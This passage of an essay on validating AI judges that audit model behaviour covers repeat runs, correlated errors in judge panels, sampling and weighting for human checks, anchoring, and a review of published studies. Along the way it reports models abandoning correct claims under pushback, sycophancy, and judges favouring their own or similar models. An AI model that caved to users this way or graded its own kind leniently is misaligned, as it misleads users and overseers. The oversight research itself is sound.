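| Check | What disagreement shows | What agreement can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
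| Same judge and prompt, run again | The labels depend partly on chance | An error the judge makes every time |
| Same judge, reworded prompt | The labels depend on the wording as well as the rule | An error that survives rewording |
| Different judge, same prompt | At least one judge is wrong, or the rule is unclear | An error both judges make |
| Judge against human labels | The judge or the people are wrong, or the rule is unclear | An error the judge shares with the people |

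Repeat runs are the easiest check, but they provide the weakest evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each score 300 chatbot answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen did so for 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so human disagreement doesn't explain the models' low correlations. Llama's scores were consistent but 23 points too high on average, and Mistral NeMo was also consistent but wrong on the German survey answers.

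Some language models used as judges give inconsistent ratings when they rate the same outputs again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha across three runs of the same judge ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. The best judge came close to 0.8 on SummaC, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources. An auditor therefore can't assume that a judge that is consistent on one task will be consistent on another.

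Repeat runs also show which differences between audited models are too small to trust. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task. The random variation was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the effects of repeat runs, wording and the choice of judge. The judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each chose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices went against its own majority choice. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority choice in 25% of the cases tested. The two judges agreed with each other on only 76% of the questions (kappa 0.51).

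These figures are probably worse than an auditor would usually see, because Yagubyan picked pairs of answers that were close in quality. The prompt test also covered only ten questions. Eleven runs were enough, on average, for a judge's majority choice to match its 50-run choice 95% of the time. But more runs only bring the auditor closer to the judge's usual answer to that prompt. If "takes back its statement" and "retracts its claim" produce different rates in the invented audit, averaging a hundred runs of either prompt won't show which rate is right.

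### Do panels of judges help?

An auditor could try to cancel out one judge's habits by taking a majority vote among several judges. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. All three are right on 72.9% of transcripts (0.9³), and exactly two are right on another 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right on 97.2%. If the three judges always make the same errors, the majority is right on only 90%, no better than a single judge.

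Agreement between the judges is misleading evidence of which situation the auditor is in. Suppose three judges in the invented audit each have the usual sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95.

| Errors of the three judges | Kappa between any two judges | Rate reported by majority vote (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.33 | 5.2% |
| Identical | 1.00 | 8.75% |

An auditor who selected the panel with the higher kappa would select the worse one. Its judges agree perfectly because they make identical errors, so together they are as wrong as any one of them. The judges with independent errors barely agree with each other, but their combined estimate of the rate is almost exactly right.

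Real judges fall somewhere in between. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a coefficient for measuring how similar models' mistakes are. It has the same form as kappa but bases chance agreement on the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so agreement at that level isn't evidence that their mistakes are similar. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the paper compared only models from different developers.

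Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time.

A formula closely related to the coder design effect converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

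equivalent number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones.

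The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

"Wrong" here means that a judge's label differs from the majority choice of 100 people. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the supposed errors are probably reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

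More accurate judges still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses in which the better response was known. The three models averaged 92% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, less often than the average single judge (71%).

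Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent in this study. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges did make the errors more independent, but weak judges' mistakes can differ simply because they make more of them. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, less often than the three leading judges from different companies.

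Correlations between models' errors on other tasks may not apply to coding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But when something unexpected happens, nearly every forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they made their forecasts independently.

Correlated errors also matter when an auditor tests whether a difference is statistically significant. Ten judges voting on 100 transcripts produce 1,000 votes, but the auditor has only 100 transcripts. In one comparison by Hossain and colleagues, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when it treated each of the 100 items as one observation.

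Panels are more useful for finding doubtful transcripts. On Kohli's first dataset, the majority was right 91% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63% when they weren't. An auditor could have people read every transcript with a split vote. People would also have to read some of the unanimous ones, because the vote is unanimous when all the judges make the same error.

### Judges that favour similar models

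Shared errors cause another problem when the judge resembles the audited model. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

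All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. This can happen even when a judge doesn't recognise related models, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it correct. So a judge from another company may still favour some of the audited models.

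In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Neither the quality of the answers nor knowing which model had written them explained the difference. The study compared the models with one another, so it doesn't establish which ranking a doctor would have chosen, but it is unlikely that all eight were the best judges of their own work.

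A judge's bias toward its own developer's models may be smaller when it applies a narrow rule than when it ranks overall quality. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each labelled the responses as refusal or compliance. GPT-5.5's labels gave OpenAI's models a refusal rate about one percentage point higher than Claude's did, while the two judges' rates for Anthropic's models differed by only 0.1 points. Comparing two judges can't reveal a bias that both have.

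### What agreement between judges can establish

The two judges in *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude, agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, with a kappa of 0.94. Three people also labelled a stratified sample of 1,000 responses. Kappa against the human consensus was 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude.

The judges may share errors that people don't make, but these figures aren't enough to show it because they come from different sets of responses. The 1,000 responses may contain a different share of refusals or more difficult cases, and either would change kappa. Calculating the kappa between the two judges on the same 1,000 responses would make the comparison fair. The 0.86 is still better evidence than the 0.94 that the labels are right, and it is close to the agreement among the three people (Fleiss's kappa 0.88).

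The choice of texts can also make judges look more consistent than they are. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used three judges from three developers to rate models' answers to Reddit questions. None of the judges was related to the audited models, which helps guard against self-preference. Alpha between the judges was at least 0.85, but half of the 10,000 items paired an answer with the wrong question, to test whether the judges could tell the difference. Judges will easily agree that most of these mismatched answers are irrelevant, so alpha was probably lower on the correctly paired answers.

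In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) relied on agreement between models without any human check. The researchers wrote codebooks for engineering students' answers about how they used AI. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then coded 756 answers independently. All three chose identical codes for 445 answers (59%), and the researchers accepted those codes. A fourth model, Claude Fable 5, chose the codes for the other 311 using the codebook, the student's answer and the three models' explanations.

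The median Fleiss's kappa across the codes was 0.88, which would be a very good result for human coders. Geng and colleagues note that this establishes reliability but not validity, because all the models "can err in the same direction". They also checked whether Claude Fable 5 favoured the codes from Claude Sonnet 5, the other Anthropic model. Its final codes were more similar to those from the OpenAI and Google models.

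That check covers only the 311 disputed answers, so an error shared by all the models would go unnoticed in the 445 undisputed ones. If unanimous models were wrong as often here as in Kohli's first dataset, about 40 of the 445 would have the wrong codes. The real number could be much lower or higher, since the tasks are very different. People could estimate it by coding a random sample of the 445.

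### When the judge changes

A developer can update or withdraw the model an auditor uses as a judge. Some model names refer to whichever version is current, so the judge can change even if the auditor's code doesn't. A change during an audit amounts to replacing the coder midway through a study. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, successive small models from the same company, agreed on only 76% of Yagubyan's questions.

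Suppose an auditor compares two models that both take back correct statements in 5% of transcripts. The judge labels the first model's 10,000 transcripts in March and the second model's 10,000 in April. Between the two months, an update raises the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.97 and leaves its sensitivity at 0.80. The reported rate is 8.75% for the first model and 6.85% for the second. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is far outside the margin of error of about ±0.7, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the models differ, even though the update made the judge more accurate.

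Fixing the judge's exact version prevents this for as long as the developer keeps that version available. Labelling the two models' transcripts in random order also helps, because an update then affects both models about equally. If the update came halfway through, both would have a reported rate of about 7.8%, which is still too high but doesn't create a false difference between them.

An auditor can detect a change in the judge, even with a small set of transcripts, by running the new version on transcripts the old one has already labelled. In a set of 1,000, the update would remove about 19 false alarms and, if nothing else changed, add no new flags. If the auditor instead compared the flagged rates in two different sets of 1,000, the margin of error would be about ±2.3 points, so a drop of about 1.9 points could easily go undetected.

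The overall rate of flagged transcripts can stay the same even if the judge has changed. A new version that misses ten more retractions and raises ten more false alarms flags as many transcripts as before. The auditor therefore has to check which labels changed and have people read those transcripts.

Any change of judge makes the old estimates of sensitivity and specificity obsolete. Hossain and colleagues recommend recalibrating a panel when its judges or task change. But the human labels remain usable as long as the codebook stays the same, so the auditor can measure the new judge's error rates by running it on the transcripts people have already labeled.

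## How should the validation sample be drawn, and how large must it be?

The validation sample is the set of transcripts that both people and the judge label. An auditor can choose it at random, include extra transcripts that probably show the behaviour, or use only transcripts the judge flagged. This choice affects how precisely a given number of human labels can estimate the judge's error rates, and whether they can estimate them at all.

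### Random samples

Only transcripts that truly show the behaviour provide evidence about sensitivity, so the margin of error depends on how many of them the sample contains. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula that Buderer published in 1996:

sample size = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (margin² × prevalence)

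The auditor needs about 62 retractions to estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Finding that many takes about 1,230 random transcripts if 5% contain a retraction, and about 6,150 if 1% do. Halving the margin to five points quadruples these numbers.

For specificity, the formula uses 1 minus the prevalence, so the sample can be much smaller when prevalence is low. At 5% prevalence, about 480 random transcripts are enough to estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points.

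To calculate the sample size, the auditor first has to guess the sensitivity and the prevalence, perhaps from a small pilot. Few medical researchers seem to do this calculation in advance. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a review of 40 diagnostic test studies in leading ophthalmology journals, only one of which reported doing so.

Ruling out a high rate takes far fewer transcripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built "scanners", language models that search AI agents' transcripts for signs that a test is flawed. They calculate that a reader who never overlooks a flaw and finds none in about 60 random transcripts can rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence. A reader who catches only half of the flaws needs about 120 transcripts.

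An auditor can estimate any quantity they want from a random sample without weighting, but 400 random transcripts from the invented audit contain only about 20 retractions and 35 flags.

### Reading only the flags

An auditor could instead read 400 of the 875 flagged transcripts to estimate the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, with a margin of error of about five points.

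A sample of only the transcripts the judge flagged can be used to estimate its precision, but not its sensitivity or specificity. Every retraction in the sample is one the judge caught, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100%, and every other transcript is a false alarm, so its specificity would appear to be zero. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias, which makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

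### Enriched samples and weights

An enriched sample deliberately contains more likely positives than the full set but also includes unflagged transcripts. If people read 200 of the 875 flagged transcripts and 200 of the 9,125 unflagged ones, they will find on average:

| | Retraction | No retraction | Transcripts that each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, 200 read | 91.4 | 108.6 | 4.4 |
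| Unflagged, 200 read | 2.2 | 197.8 | 45.6 |

Calculated directly from these counts, sensitivity is 91.4 ÷ 93.6, or 0.98, and specificity is 197.8 ÷ 306.4, or 0.65. Both estimates are badly wrong because flagged transcripts make up half of the sample but less than 9% of the full set.

Weighting each transcript by the inverse of its selection probability, as in design-based supervised learning, corrects these estimates. The last column gives the weights. The weighted counts are 400 retractions caught and 100 missed, which restores the true sensitivity of 0.80, and specificity returns to 0.95. Kappa also has to be calculated from the weighted counts, as would an overall agreement rate from Pew's enriched sample.

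Weighting can change a real result just as much. Mohl and colleagues aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. One scanner used GPT-5.4 to look for tasks that didn't make the required answer format clear. Reviewers confirmed 20 such cases, of which the scanner had flagged 14, giving an apparent sensitivity of 0.70. Weighting lowered the estimate to 0.25, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.51, because the six missed cases represented many more among the unflagged transcripts that nobody had read.

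### Too few missed cases

Weighting gives the right answer on average, but the estimate from any single sample can be far off. In the enriched sample from the invented audit, the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on how many missed retractions happen to be among the 200 unflagged transcripts.

| Missed retractions found | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.00 |
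| 1 | 24% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 11% | 0.69 |
| 5 or more | 7% | 0.64 or lower |

In about one sample in nine, the judge seems to miss nothing.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this problem in published medical research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a sensitivity of 100% after weighting, but only 122 of its 435 participants received the definitive examination, which found no cases that the test had missed. A single missed case would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 missed cases, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its sensitivity of 65% by only three points.

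So an auditor should always publish the number of missed cases behind a sensitivity estimate. If that number is zero, a lower confidence limit is less misleading than an estimate of 1.00. When a sample of 200 unflagged transcripts contains no missed cases, up to about 1.5% of all unflagged transcripts could still be missed cases, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the full set would contain 136 missed retractions, and sensitivity would be only 0.75.

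The enriched sample is worse than a random one for estimating sensitivity, with a margin of error of about 21 points versus 18 for 400 random transcripts. It contains over four times as many retractions, but the judge flagged nearly all of the extra ones. A random sample of 400 includes about 365 unflagged transcripts and therefore about four missed retractions, rather than the enriched sample's two. If the judge's flag is the only information available for choosing transcripts, the best split of 400 labels for estimating sensitivity is about 41 flagged and 359 unflagged, which is close to what random selection gives.

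### A second detector

To do better, the auditor needs a way to guess which unflagged transcripts contain a retraction. This could be the judge's score, if it gives one, or a second detector, such as a keyword search for "you're right" or another model with a broader prompt.

Suppose a second detector marks 1,000 of the 9,125 unflagged transcripts as suspicious, and these contain 80 of the 100 missed retractions. The auditor now samples three groups, or strata, separately. People read 100 flagged transcripts, 150 suspicious ones and 150 of the remaining 8,125. On average they should find about 12 missed retractions, and the chance of finding none is negligible.

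The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for four ways of using 400 human labels, after weighting.

| Estimate (true value) | Random | Flagged only | 200 flagged, 200 unflagged | Three strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (46%) | ±17 points | ±5 points | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| Sensitivity (80%) | ±18 points | None | ±21 points | ±13 points |
| Specificity (95%) | ±2.2 points | None | ±0.6 points | ±0.9 points |
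| Prevalence (5%) | ±2.1 points | None | ±1.4 points | ±1.2 points |
| Kappa, judge and humans (0.55) | ±0.16 | None | ±0.09 | ±0.10 |

Sampling from three strata does better than random sampling in every row. For estimating sensitivity, it is as good as a random sample of about 740 transcripts. But there is still roughly a 30% chance that the 150 transcripts drawn from the least suspicious stratum will include a retraction the classifier missed. That transcript would count as 54 missed retractions, enough to lower a sensitivity estimate from 0.83 to 0.75.

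Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this approach on 1.7 million online comments that already had human labels for toxicity. Their "judge" was a filter of ten keywords, which was right about 95% of the time but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. They used a separate classifier to score the comments the filter let through, then divided those comments into equal-sized strata by score. They labelled a few comments from each stratum as a pilot and put most of the remaining labels where the pilot results were most mixed, because a stratum that is almost all harmless or almost all toxic needs few labels.

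The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. Using too many strata wasted labels on the pilot. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still assign every label and the weights correct for how the items were selected.

A second detector will help much less if it misses the same cases as the judge. If neither detects polite retractions, the transcripts containing them stay in the largest stratum, where people read fewer than one in fifty.

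### Unequal chances of selection

An auditor can give each transcript its own chance of selection, based on a risk score, instead of dividing transcripts into strata. Pinterest uses this method every day to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). Each item's chance rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small minimum ensures that every item people saw could be selected. The samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone, depending on the policy.

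Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and squaring it narrowed the interval by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as it was with the plain score. The cause is the occasional violation with a low score. In the invented audit, a retraction with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection would count as 1,000 retractions if it were drawn, twice as many as the full set contains.

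Combining strata with unequal selection chances limits this danger. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested the combination on six datasets. For a handwritten-digit classifier that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about a ninth of the mean squared error of 100 random labels. On a breast cancer dataset, unequal chances alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but the combination still did better than random sampling. On two other datasets, unequal chances alone did better than the combination.

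The savings are much smaller when there are no rare cases to look for. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that varying the share of human reviews saves at most 12.9% of those reviews, even when the judge predicts human ratings very well on some dimensions and poorly on others.

Another option is to read more of the transcripts on which the judge is uncertain. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes one version that takes only the texts with the lowest confidence. Such a sample can't be used to estimate overall error rates, even with weighting, because the confident labels had no chance of selection and some of them may be wrong. A safer version in the same paper predicts how likely the model is to be wrong on each text, samples in proportion to that likelihood, and draws 10% of the sample uniformly. Whatever the method, the auditor should record each transcript's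 probability of selection when drawing the sample, because it is often impossible to reconstruct later.

Auditors sometimes write artificial examples to get more positives. Mohl and colleagues did so while developing their scanners but kept these examples out of the test. When they told an agent to say that it had seen the answers, the scanners nearly always detected this, but real agents seldom say so. Sensitivity could likewise be far higher for artificial retractions than for real ones.

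### Every model, language and type of task

A judge's errors can differ between audited models, so each model needs its own human labels. They can differ just as much between subject areas. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers with a Youden's J of 0.40 in maths and 0.09 in biology.

One of Mohl and colleagues' scanners, meant to report agents that had access to the answers, failed on a type of transcript missing from its development set. In conversations between a customer and a shop's assistant, the GPT-5.4 version treated order details that came up in the normal course of the conversation as leaked answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same prompt, did not make this mistake.

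A random sample can easily leave a small group almost unchecked. If 5% of the transcripts in the hypothetical audit are in Portuguese, a random sample of 400 will include about 20 Portuguese transcripts, with about one retraction among them. The auditor can instead make each language a stratum and sample the small strata at a higher rate.

Sensitivity usually can't be estimated precisely for every group. Three models and four languages make 12 groups, and 62 retractions in each would be 744, more than the full set contains. Specificity is easier to estimate, since about 100 transcripts without a retraction give it to within roughly four points, which is enough to detect a judge that badly misreads one language.

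### Several replies from one conversation

If the auditor labels single replies instead of whole transcripts, replies from the same conversation aren't independent evidence. A model that has given way in one turn is likely to stick to its new position in the next, and a judge that misreads the first reply will probably misread the second. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and the loss of information follows a formula much like the one for coders' correlated errors:

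design effect = 1 + (replies per conversation − 1) × correlation within conversations

If a sample has four replies from each of 100 conversations, and the correlation within conversations is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the 400 labels carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. Sampling one reply from each of 400 conversations would avoid this loss, but people would have to read more context.

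Confidence intervals also have to account for clustering. An auditor who uses the bootstrap should resample whole conversations, not single replies. Likewise, when several models answer the same questions, the auditor should resample questions and keep all the answers to each one together, as Fiedler does with two models.

### Transcripts that shaped the prompt

If the final test reuses transcripts that helped to shape the judge's prompt, it tends to overstate the judge's accuracy, because the prompt may have been chosen partly for lucky results on those transcripts. Suppose an auditor tries ten prompts on the same 20 retractions, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 0.80. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one prompt catches 18 or more of the 20. The auditor would pick that prompt and report a sensitivity of at least 0.90. Similar prompts usually make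 overlapping errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

Each conversation, and preferably each task, must be used either to develop the prompt or to validate it. Holding out random replies isn't enough if other replies from the same conversation helped shape the prompt. Mohl and colleagues used two benchmarks for both development and testing but never put the same task in both sets, and they stopped changing the scanners before the test.

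### Labelling without the judge's answer

People who see the judge's label before choosing their own tend to drift towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Seeing a language model's suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. When models were scored against these labels, F1 was up to 0.56 higher in some categories than when they were scored against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

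Mohl and colleagues' results may also show a trace of anchoring. Their reviewers could see the scanners' output for the test transcripts but not for the development transcripts. Weighted kappa was higher on the test transcripts in seven of eight comparisons, even though scanners should agree with people less on new material. For one scanner it rose from 0.19 to 0.74. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the two sets came partly from different benchmarks.

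Human labellers can guess the judge's labels in an enriched sample if they receive the flagged transcripts first or know that half of the sample was flagged. The auditor should therefore shuffle the strata together and not tell the labellers how many transcripts come from each.

The judge's labels can still be useful afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling multilingual text, showed annotators the model's output only after they had chosen their own labels, and the output included some cases they had missed. An expert then reviewed texts chosen mainly because their labels disagreed. An auditor should also include some texts whose labels agreed, because reviewing only disagreements can move people's labels towards the judge's but never away from them.

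### How much to code twice

One careful reader may be enough for a plain fact, such as whether an agent's command succeeded. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to analysing transcripts, recommends several readers for anything subjective. It lists the right size for a validation sample as an open question.

For a rare behaviour, the number of positives that two people have coded matters more than the percentage of the sample they both code. Double-coding a tenth of 400 random transcripts would cover only about two retractions. The two careful coders in the earlier example have a kappa of 0.86. If both read 200 random transcripts, the margin of error on that kappa is about ±0.16, too wide to tell whether their reliability is excellent or mediocre. They would both have to read about 540 to reduce it to ±0.10.

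It is therefore worth paying two people to read all 400 transcripts in the enriched sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged, which contains about 94 retractions. The weights still matter, because the same two coders would have an unweighted kappa of about 0.91 on this sample. If the auditor can't afford to double-code everything, the second person should read a random part of every stratum, including the unflagged transcripts. One wrong label on an unflagged transcript changes the estimated number of missed retractions by about 46, while one on a flagged transcript changes the retraction count by only about four.

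## What do published checks of behaviour classifiers report?

An auditor can draw a careful validation sample only if people are allowed to read the texts. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline to classify a representative sample of conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI calls the largest study yet of how consumers use ChatGPT. People were not allowed to read the conversations, and OpenAI confirms in *How people are using ChatGPT* that the researchers did not read users' messages.

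### Classifying messages to ChatGPT

The study mainly classifies what users write rather than how the model behaves, but the measurement problem is the same as in an audit. In one prompt, for example, a language model reads a conversation and must answer 1 if the last user message is likely to be part of the user's work and 0 if not. Other prompts are for sorting messages by topic or by what the user wants.

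The researchers checked their prompts on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods, the check covered 149 conversations, and the kappa between human labellers was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality.

Both values are far below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. The 0.13 may partly reflect a lopsided set of labels. But if people really can't agree on whether an interaction went well, there is no reference label to test a judge against.

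The 0.46 for topics matters more because topics are among the study's main results. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together make up nearly 80% of conversations. This combined figure is probably more reliable than the three separate ones, because moving a conversation from one of these categories to another doesn't change the total. For example, a question about how to treat a cold could count as guidance or as information.

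The blog post also suggests that the classifier could have produced the study's best-known trend, a rise in the share of messages unrelated to work from 53% to 73% in about a year. Stable errors couldn't have created that rise, because they shrink a true difference to J times its size. With the invented judge's J of 0.75, a measured rise of 20 points would mean a true rise of about 27. Errors could produce the trend only if the classifier became much worse at recognising work messages during the year, perhaps because people began using ChatGPT for unfamiliar kinds of work.

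The level of the work share is less certain than its trend. If 45 of the 149 conversations were about work and the classifier caught 80% of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 0.68 to 0.92. Even if its specificity were known to be exactly 0.95, correcting the measured work share of 27% could then give anything from 25% to 35%. These error rates would also come from WildChat users, who knew that researchers would keep their chats and may write differently from other ChatGPT users.

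Some of the disagreement probably comes from missing rules. The blogger ended an invented work conversation with a casual message, and the classifier labelled it 0, meaning not about work. That label is wrong if the rule is to consider the context, but right if the message itself has to be about work. Either rule could be defended because the study counts messages, but the coders and the classifier need to use the same one.

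*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reuses the earlier prompts for work, intent and topic. It did no validation of its own, on the grounds that earlier research had validated the categories. This is partly reasonable, since the Australian conversations also come from WildChat. But reusing the topic code does not improve its human kappa of 0.46, and if the model behind the prompt has changed, the earlier check is weak evidence of the new model's accuracy.

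A study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), ran its own check. One author labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's labels, and 194 remained after ambiguous cases were dropped. The classifier that separates work, coursework and personal use matched the author's labels on 88% of these, with a kappa of 0.82.

Accuracy ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. With about 50 conversations per country, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is roughly ±12 points, so the classifier may be equally accurate in both countries. The study had only one coder, so it can't show whether a second person would have chosen the same labels. That coder read the Urdu and Portuguese conversations in English translation.

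### The checks side by side

Four studies from 2026 checked judges that label model outputs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues) examines how models reply when users dispute an answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues) tests whether models go easier on people when addressing them directly. *EUDAIMONIA* looks for behaviour such as flattery, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* scores equations that models propose.

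| Study | Texts labelled by people | Coders | Sampling | Kappa between people | Kappa, judge and people | Intervals | Agreement by audited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, four countries | 194 | One author | About 50 per country | None (one coder) | 0.82 | For accuracy | By country instead |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first check | 90 | Six from the research group, two per reply | Requirements pooled | 0.76 | 0.71 | No | No |
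| *EUDAIMONIA*, second check | 180 | Six, two per reply | 20 per requirement | 0.73 | 0.65 | No | No |
| Alnasser and colleagues, fate of the claim | 320, of which 100 twice | Two experts | Stratified by model, task, topic and type of challenge | 0.54 | 0.52 | No | No |
| Li and colleagues, two datasets | 70 each | Three experts | Stratified | 0.72 and 0.82 | 0.78 and 0.76 | No | No |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, three scores | 135 each | Five experts | 15 from each of nine models | 0.76, 0.87 and 0.84 | 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 | Yes | No |

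The kappas in different rows can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks differ. Within a row, the judge's kappa is usually close to the human coders', though the details are less reassuring in several cases.

### Did the model keep its claim?

The study by Alnasser and colleagues is the closest of these to the invented audit. They put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, classified each reply by whether it maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim, and labelled apologies separately.

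That separation is necessary. The models apologised in 33% of replies but kept their original claim in 59% of those, so about 19% of all replies combined an apology with an unchanged claim. They abandoned or replaced the claim in only 17% of all replies. A judge that treated every apology as a retraction would therefore produce more false alarms than there were retractions.

Apologies were easy to label, with a kappa of 0.94 between the judge and the first expert. On what happened to the claim, their kappa was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between the two experts, so the judge passes the usual comparison with human agreement.

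However, the two experts agreed on 69 of the 100 replies they both coded, and the judge chose their label on only 31 of those 69 (45%). When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched the experts' shared label 85% of the time. The researchers sensibly advise more caution about the four separate categories than about whether the model kept or dropped its claim.

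The 31 out of 69 is also hard to reconcile with the judge's other results. The judge matched the first expert on 227 of all 320 replies (71%). On the 100 that both experts coded, it could have matched the first expert at most 62 times, on 31 of the 69 replies where the experts agreed and all 31 where they disagreed. It must then have matched at least 165 of the other 220 (75%). A judge should do better on replies that both experts coded the same way, but this one apparently did much worse. The paper's explanation for the low figure, that degrees of revision are hard to distinguish, doesn't account for this pattern. The 100 replies may have been unusually difficult, or one of the published figures may be wrong.

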